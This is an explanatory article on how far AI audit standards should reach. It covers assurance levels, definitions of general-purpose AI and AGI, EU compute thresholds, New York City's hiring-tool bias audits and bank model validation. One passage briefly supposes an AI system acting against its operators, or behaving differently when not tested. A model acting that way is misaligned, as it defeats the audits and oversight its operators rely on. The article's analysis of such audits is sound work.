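# How far AI audit standards should reach: narrow models, general-purpose systems and future general intelligence

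## What is an AI audit standard, and what does its scope decide?

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. A bank might commission one for its credit-scoring model, or an employer for the software that sorts its job applications. An AI audit standard sets rules for how auditors carry out and report these examinations. Its scope decides which systems the standard covers, how much of each system auditors examine, and which kinds of harm they look for.

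In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) trace interest in AI audits to researchers in AI ethics, who wanted assurance that companies keep to principles such as fairness and transparency, and to working auditors, who know how awkward such checks are to do. People bring different assumptions to the term "AI audit", and Ema and colleagues warn that they end up arguing past one another. In Japan, where the authors were writing, no law at the time required an audit of AI as such. But if a company relied on an AI system to prepare its accounts, and the system mattered enough to the result, the financial auditors had to test the controls around it.

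### Audit, evaluation, verification and assurance

Auditing an AI system involves more than testing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the most advanced AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Asking a chatbot a thousand questions and counting the wrong answers is an evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computation it used in training. An auditor may use both, but must also judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

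*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) counts red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a form of auditing. The narrower usage, which excludes red-teaming, is more helpful when the topic is scope. A red team can report ways of breaking a chatbot before anyone has decided what level of weakness is acceptable, but an auditor needs that decision to reach a conclusion.

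Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion gives to people who did not take part in the audit. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants, defines two levels of assurance in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion directly, such as that the reported figures are sound. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

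Neither grade is a guarantee, because auditors test samples and the evidence they collect is usually persuasive but seldom conclusive. The public tends to expect more, such as the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues call this difference the "expectations gap", a term from accounting.

### Rules for AI, rules for audits, and enforcement

Manheim and colleagues distinguish three things that debates about "AI standards" often confuse. An AI standard sets out what an AI system must do, or what its vendor must do with it. An AI audit standard sets out how auditors should work. Regulatory oversight is the enforcement of law and policy, and regulators may or may not use audits to do it.

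In the dispute over copyrighted training data, for example, an auditor can establish whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted material and what it did to keep such material out. Regulators and the public have to decide whether the developer was entitled to use it. Manheim and colleagues compare this to the audit of an insolvent company. Accountants who find that a firm owes more than it owns have done their job, and the firm has not failed the audit. But if the firm lies to the auditors, on their view, the auditors should report the lie even if the firm corrects the figure once caught, because its other statements can no longer be trusted either.

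Rules for auditors can be hard to separate from rules for AI. Elsewhere in the same paper, Manheim and colleagues want standard-setting groups to define tests that models must pass, with development or release halted for those that fail. That is an enforceable rule about AI, and it goes well beyond telling auditors how to work. The distinction is still useful because widening one kind of rule need not widen the others. For example, a legislature could require audits of every AI system on the market without limiting how those systems behave.

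Audits can go ahead even without a law behind them. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can hold a company to its own published policies or to the industry's best practice. But they also note that if a company promises only to have thought about safety before release, an auditor has almost nothing to check.

### What an auditor needs before starting

ISAE 3000 is a good yardstick for arguments about scope because it was written by people with no stake in them. It covers subjects as different as sustainability reports, legal compliance and value for money. It remains in force, and narrow amendments by the IAASB (2026) on auditors' use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

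Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined. With AI, this will usually be the developer or the company that deploys the system. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are the people the auditor writes the report for, perhaps a regulator or a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. The type of engagement determines who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the developer might calculate its tool's error rate and the auditor would check the figure, while in a direct engagement the auditor calculates it.

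Before accepting the work, the auditor must establish that the parties have suitable roles, that users will have access to the criteria, that the conclusion will go into a written report, and that the audit has a rational purpose. The auditor must also establish that the subject is appropriate, the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. These last three preconditions depend on what the auditor will examine, so they bear directly on scope.

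An appropriate subject is one that an auditor can identify and measure consistently against criteria, the benchmarks for the audit. Criteria must be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different auditors apply them in similar circumstances. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same business. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved to the customer's liking, while another might use repeat purchases over three months.

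The auditor must expect to get enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support the conclusion. That depends partly on the subject, since claims about the future tend to have less objective evidence than claims about the past. It also depends on access, because a company can withhold records.

If a precondition is missing, the auditor first tries to fix this with whoever commissioned the work. If that fails, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it, in which case the report may not claim to follow the standard. The IAASB states that a subject or criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so the auditor cannot solve the problem by offering this weaker grade. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the auditor may examine that aspect alone, and may need to make clear in the report that the conclusion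 does not cover the rest.

### The three choices of scope

Manheim and colleagues call the scope of AI audit standards "both complex and critical" because AI spans narrow machine-learning models, general AI systems and, potentially, fully general intelligences. A narrow model does one defined task, such as scoring loan applicants. A general-purpose model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, handles a wide range of tasks. A general intelligence, which by most accounts does not exist yet, would match or exceed people at essentially all intellectual work. Manheim and colleagues write that auditors currently examine narrow systems within their own fields, while developers train general ones to refuse requests in fields where problems arise. They consider these refusals a temporary and partial safeguard, and they would have a standing board decide the scope of the standards.

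Setting a standard's scope means choosing which AI to cover, what to examine and which harms count. An audit can examine the model (the trained component), the system (the model with the software, filters and settings around it), the application (the use of the system for a particular purpose) or the company.

Two AI auditing proposals can differ in which systems they cover, what auditors examine and which problems they look for. Brundage and colleagues cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best, and focus mainly on developers that keep their models' internal parameters private. They want auditors to examine the whole company. The harms they list are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Ema and colleagues start from AI that recognises and predicts,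 and add a closing chapter on systems that generate text and images. They consider audits of the system itself and of the provider's internal controls, and would have auditors check properties including fairness, transparency and safety. A small recruitment model is a central case for Ema and colleagues but falls outside the other proposal. Someone reading a clean report under either scheme would learn nothing about most of what the other covers.

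A company can also use an audit's scope to mislead. The IAASB has auditors consider the case of a company that commissions a report on environmental programmes with good results and leaves out more significant ones that went worse. An AI developer could similarly submit only the product with the fewest problems.

### Three claims put to the preconditions

The first claim is that "this hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates". Its subject is easy to identify once the auditor has fixed the version of the tool, the employer and the period. Evidence should exist in the employer's records, provided the employer recorded applicants' sex. The criteria are incomplete, because "similar" doesn't set a benchmark. If 400 men and 300 women apply and the tool selects 80 men and 54 women, the rates are 20% and 18%. The tool would pass if the lower rate had to be at least four-fifths of the higher,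 since it is nine-tenths, but fail if the gap could be no more than one percentage point. This is why Ema and colleagues insist on a shared definition of fairness beforehand. Once the benchmark is set, the claim meets all three preconditions. The conclusion would cover only selection rates for men and women; the tool might still treat disabled applicants badly or pick poor candidates of both sexes.

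The claim "This chatbot is safe" fails an earlier precondition because it lacks suitable criteria. An auditor can identify the subject, but only by version and date. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to the next, then began to accept images and generate them. To judge safety, the auditor would also need to know whom the chatbot should be safe for, which harms count and how often it may go wrong. One of the safety questions that Ema and colleagues list is whether there is any possibility that the system may harm the user. Every existing chatbot would fail that test if it were read literally. Without a benchmark, an auditor can't tell what evidence would be enough.

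A prominent pledge has the same gap. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor cannot measure a model against that phrase alone. The companies also promised controls to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. That promise is closer to something testable, but the companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

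Narrowing the claim about the chatbot makes it possible to audit. "This version refused at least 99% of a published set of requests for help with building weapons" has a subject, a criterion and obtainable evidence, but it covers much less than most people would take "safe" to mean.

"This future system will never act against its operators" lacks all three. There is no system to identify or measure. The criterion is unclear, because refusing an unlawful order would be acting against the operators in one sense and perhaps not in another. And no amount of testing could establish "never". Even with a finished system, 1,000 independent trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That result would apply to real use only if the trials resembled it and the system behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

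The IAASB allows for forward-looking subjects and expects weaker evidence about them, so the reference to the future is not what disqualifies the claim. In an audit of the company itself, an auditor could accept a claim about the present that bears on the same worry, for example that the company has a written procedure for stopping a training run when staff raise concerns, and has followed it on each occasion in the past year.

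## How do laws and researchers separate narrow AI, general-purpose AI and general intelligence?

An audit standard that covers only some kinds of AI needs definitions that an auditor can apply. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, examined the first draft of the EU's AI Act as a scheme for auditing. One of their main requests was that lawmakers turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. They also described a trade-off in which a broad definition may last longer, because it does not depend on technical features that soon change, but can cover systems that need no regulation. Definitions of narrow AI, general-purpose AI and general intelligence involve the same trade-off.

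### Narrow and general AI

Under ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI terminology, narrow AI focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem, while general AI handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. A note adds that many people use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) more strictly, for systems that can do every task a human can. The standard therefore has two main categories, while the debate about audits has three. Under the standard's definitions, an ordinary chatbot counts as general AI.

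The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, uses three categories. Narrow AI performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. AGI is a hypothetical model or system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

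These definitions work well for clear cases such as credit scoring and chatbots. For systems in between, the classification depends on how the auditor counts tasks, and neither document has a rule for counting them. Bengio and colleagues treat AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this kind to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind to them, or design new peptides. An auditor could reasonably count all of that as one task and classify the model as narrow. The definitions are therefore not reliable audit criteria for systems near this boundary.

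### The EU test for general-purpose models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in July 2025. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines still leave "significant generality" undefined.

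The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out an indicative two-part test for general-purpose AI models. The developer must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train the model. The model must also be able to generate language, as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because they are flexible enough to serve many tasks. It says that training a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a large amount of data typically takes 10^23 FLOP.

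An auditor can check the computation with a common estimate, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and then by six. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The estimate for that model is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Another model in the article has only one billion parameters but is over the threshold, because its developer used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train it over 370,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips.

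Calculating the total from processor hours requires an assumption about how fast the chips ran. The figure of 6.5 × 10^23 implies an average of about half the H100's top speed. The total would fall below 10^23 only if the average were less than a tenth of top speed, so even a rough check would show which side of that threshold the model is on. An auditor with access to the training records could report this with some confidence.

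That conclusion would not establish that the model is general-purpose in law. The European Commission accepts that a model above the line may lack significant generality and that one below it may have enough. For instance, a model that produces text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP could still be able only to transcribe speech. Technology's Legal Edge gives weather modelling as a use likely to fall outside the definition. In these exceptional cases, the auditor still has to interpret the undefined phrase "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines also aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

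The Commission's working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which was raised in the final text, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The model with 3.8 billion parameters would have been above the draft threshold but is below the final one. A computation threshold is easy to verify, but it measures the computation used in training, and only indirectly what the model can do. A higher threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, brings heavier duties.

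AlphaFold 3 would not meet the Commission's two-part indicative test, however much computation went into it, because its outputs are molecular structures. Bengio and colleagues, however, list it as general-purpose AI. If an audit standard used the term "general-purpose AI" without choosing between these two meanings, it would be unclear whether the standard covered biological models.

### Hard cases between model and system

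Many systems combine something general with something narrow, so an auditor first has to decide which of the two a definition applies to. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which described a model only by its relation to a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture (the way the network is laid out), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

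Suppose a hospital trains a general-purpose model further on X-ray images so that it drafts radiology reports. This fine-tuning changes the model under Sun and colleagues' definition, because it changes the parameters. Adding a standing instruction before every conversation to discuss only radiology would change the system but not the model.

Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI by what it is designed to do and general-purpose AI by what it can do, so the tuned model, designed for radiology, would fit both definitions if it can still write contracts. Capability is the better test for an auditor, who can give the model requests outside radiology and see whether it handles them competently. The hospital's intentions are harder to check, and its staff may not keep to them.

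Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the hospital's original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the hospital would have to use more than 10^24, which is ten times the amount that marks out a general-purpose model in the first place. Hardly any hospital would, and one that did would only have to document its changes and the new training data. The rule determines who is responsible for the model, but not whether the tuned version is still general, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

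A narrow product built on a general model is a different case, because nobody has to retrain the model. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot is a narrow application, but it may run on another company's general-purpose model. An auditor who wrote only that "the AI" was narrow would mislead readers about how the chatbot might respond to requests unrelated to customer service.

Disputes over real products show why auditors have to state which layer of an AI system an audit covers. Sun and colleagues describe how China prosecuted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, for producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then its underlying model. The service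 returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model, and disclosures could not remove it. Checking only the added components would have suited AlienChat but missed the data problem in ChatGPT.

Companies may also define a system's boundaries to suit themselves. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. An auditor who accepted that separation would have examined the algorithm but not the database. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law.

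The last case is an agent assembled from several models. An agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. One might combine five models, each trained with 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Together they used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission applies its compute threshold to each model separately, and none of the five reaches it. The AI Act also uses the term "general-purpose AI system", but only for systems based on a general-purpose model. Unless one of the five showed significant generality despite being below the threshold, the agent would count as neither a general-purpose model nor a general-purpose system, even if it could book travel, write software and manage a budget.

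Bengio and colleagues avoid this gap because their definition of general-purpose AI includes systems as well as models. This is the safer approach for an audit standard. An agent's range of tasks comes from the whole system, so the auditor should test the whole system. However, a system is less stable than a single model. If the developer replaces one of the five models with a newer version, the auditor's conclusion may no longer apply.

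### Three definitions of general intelligence

Researchers disagree more widely about general intelligence, including on whether it is a single threshold or a scale. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. An Emerging system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The same levels apply to narrow systems, and Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold as Superhuman. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI.

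An AI reaches a level as a general system if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for later work, and an auditor could not rate a system without one. A system at the 95th percentile on 60% of the tasks and the 20th on the rest would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but no better than Emerging if "most" means nine in ten.

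*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make the concept measurable, the paper uses a theory of human intelligence that psychologists rely on to design tests. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does.

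This comes closest to criteria that an auditor could use, since it has a fixed list of abilities, a stated benchmark and a numerical score. But the weights are a choice, and changing them changes the score. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its 57 points came from the nine other abilities, which together are worth 90. If memory storage counted for a quarter of the total and the others shared the rest equally, the same model would score 47.5%. Two auditors would also have to use the same test questions to reach the same score. A high total can hide a disabling weakness, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember the previous day's work.

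OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the other two definitions, this one is about paid work, which is closer to what employers and governments care about. But an auditor would need to know which jobs count, whether to weight them by wages or by hours, and which people the system has to outperform. Also, once an AI can do a job very cheaply, the job may lose much of its market value, and it would then count for less in a measure weighted by current wages.

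### The panel that was to verify AGI

For some years, OpenAI's commercial agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces their attempts to find one. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would be reached when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

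Profits are easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but they are a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people bought it, and a very capable system could earn less than that because competitors sold something similar for less. The test also depended on what systems were able to earn, which is a forecast and harder to audit than profits already made.

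In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Agrees to End Revenue-Sharing With OpenAI*, OpenAI would also have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel found that OpenAI had reached AGI.

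The arrangement resembled an attestation engagement, with OpenAI making the claim and the panel checking it. This was a sensible way to handle a conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. But even an independent panel would have needed a benchmark, and the Charter's wording leaves so much open that honest experts could have reached either conclusion. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that their "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. Outsiders would have needed to see that definition to rely on the panel's verdict.

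Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison and The Verge both infer that the clause has ended. Both companies had strong reasons to settle on a workable definition of AGI, but they set fixed dates for the payments and the licence instead. A finding that AGI had arrived would therefore no longer decide either, which makes the inference reasonable.

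### Is general intelligence still in the future?

The leading models of late 2026 clearly count as general AI under ISO/IEC 22989, as general-purpose AI under Bengio and colleagues' definition, and as general-purpose models under the EU's test. It is less clear whether they meet the three definitions of general intelligence.

On many tasks, the best models are now well above their 2023 rating on the scale by Morris and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. They also warned that such tests tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, and that the same systems failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. Models have advanced a long way since then. Competent AGI is a defensible rating today and Expert AGI is arguable,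 depending on the list of tasks. GPT-5 scored 57% on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, but that score is more than a year old and probably too low for its successors. To reach 100%, a model would need full marks in all ten abilities, including long-term memory.

AGI as the Charter defines it has probably not arrived, because employers still pay people for most economically valuable work. Their continued employment is weak evidence, though, since firms reorganise slowly and the law reserves some jobs for humans.

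On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new name covers exactly the same systems. The order therefore does not affect the distinctions between narrow AI, general-purpose AI and general intelligence, but it may confuse people who read audit reports, because a federal document can now call a credit-scoring model "super intelligence". Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to consider.

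Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that, outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. An audit standard that used the term "superintelligence" would have to state which meaning applies.

General intelligence is still in the future if it means matching people at essentially all intellectual work. Under ISO's looser definition, chatbots already qualified when Morris and colleagues were writing. The strict definition is more useful for deciding the scope of audits, because the looser one doesn't separate general intelligence from general-purpose models. But current systems meet some parts of the strict definition and not others, and that may remain true for years. A standard with special rules for general intelligence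 would therefore need a list of tasks and a pass mark before a developer claimed or denied having built it.

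## How well do existing audits cover narrow models?

Narrow models are the easiest AI systems to audit. A hiring tool or a credit score does one job, so an auditor can usually identify the subject of the audit, agree on a measure of success and look up past decisions. Three regimes check such models or soon will: New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, the validation of models inside American banks, and the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems. All three have a reasonably clear subject, but each has gaps in its criteria or evidence, and only New York makes companies publish the findings.

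### New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate.

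The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selected. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 50 of 100 men, the rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.

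Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then compares the shares in the same way. But the median may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 500 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 100, of whom 80 are men. The published ratio would be 1.00, even though a woman's chance of an interview was a quarter of a man's.

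Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that deals with discrimination at work, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.60 might therefore face a claim under federal law, but it could publish the figure and keep using the tool under Local Law 144. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the city attaches no consequence to that result.

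A fixed pass mark would have its own problems with small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify this and still report the group's size and rate. This avoids ratios that mean very little, but the smallest minorities often drop out of the results.

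Without a benchmark, an auditor can conclude that the tool's arithmetic is right, but not that the tool is fair. This narrow conclusion could still be useful if the arithmetic used good data.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

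The city's rule requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data instead. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; Gerchick and colleagues could not tell what the others had used. In at least one audit, the test data was worthless because the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough applicants, random scores give every group nearly the same rate, so the result would look fair however the tool behaved.

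Historical data has a different weakness, which is that several employers may pool their records for one audit of the same tool. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' data. One that has used it must contribute its own records, but they may be a tiny part of the total. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by different employers, apparently from the same analysis. A job applicant who reads such a report learns how the tool performed across a group of companies, which may have used different cut-offs and hired for different jobs. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for.

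Missing information about applicants is more common still. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 (if the tool rejected them all) to 1.27 (if it selected them all). Gerchick and colleagues estimated that, under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios were still too uncertain to show that a tool meets the rule.

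Auditors also sometimes calculated the ratio differently. An impact ratio should not exceed 1, because its denominator is the rate of the most-selected group. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the denominator. Auditors applied the city's formula too inconsistently for it to count as a reliable criterion under ISAE 3000.

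Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain part of this variation. The city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas sells these audits, see problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they describe building software to automate the audits and list the law's data requirements, its metrics and the reliability of the data among the points that need attention. Eticas would gain from a more demanding law because it also has a broader auditing method, but its complaints match what Gerchick and colleagues found in the reports.

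### Employers that published nothing

Few employers have posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

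The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including those of staff. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these. Two companies could buy the same product, and only the one that gave its scores the most weight would need an audit. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

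The study was limited to employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to take professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Neither limitation could explain much of the shortage of audit reports, since the law requires employers to post those publicly.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and a large discrimination case could cost an employer far more than the city penalty it risks by publishing nothing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market break the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One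 employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started looking.

Nine of 386 ratios were low, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one low ratio in 53% of audits. Both findings can hold because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small number of low ones can affect a large share of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had another year of reports to draw on.

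The city did little to find employers breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

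Of the three preconditions, New York's audits are weakest on evidence, even though employers and vendors should hold most of the records an auditor needs. The subject of an audit can be defined in principle, but pooled data and missing job titles often make it unclear. The criteria provide a formula but no benchmark for judging the result.

### Model validation in American banks

Banks have much better evidence about their models because they can see whether borrowers repay their loans. American regulators have had joint guidance on checking these models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued its version as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. They expect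 it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A credit-scoring model clearly meets this definition, but simple spreadsheet sums and software that follows fixed rules without such theories do not. Validating a credit-scoring model involves three kinds of work.

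Reviewers first assess whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For instance, if the developers trained a credit-scoring model only on loans from years of low unemployment, the reviewers should ask how well it would work in a recession. When a model is too complex for anyone to check the theory behind it directly, reviewers can compare it with other models or use interpretability measures, which estimate how a model arrives at its outputs.

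Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, 35 defaults would be more than three standard deviations too many, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But borrowers tend to default together when the economy weakens, so the reviewers would have to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. The bank might then adjust or rebuild the model.

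Monitoring continues after the bank approves the model because the bank's customers, products and markets change. A score that predicted defaults well among homeowners may do badly when the bank starts lending to students. The guidance also warns that a sound model can be risky if people use it for something it was not designed for.

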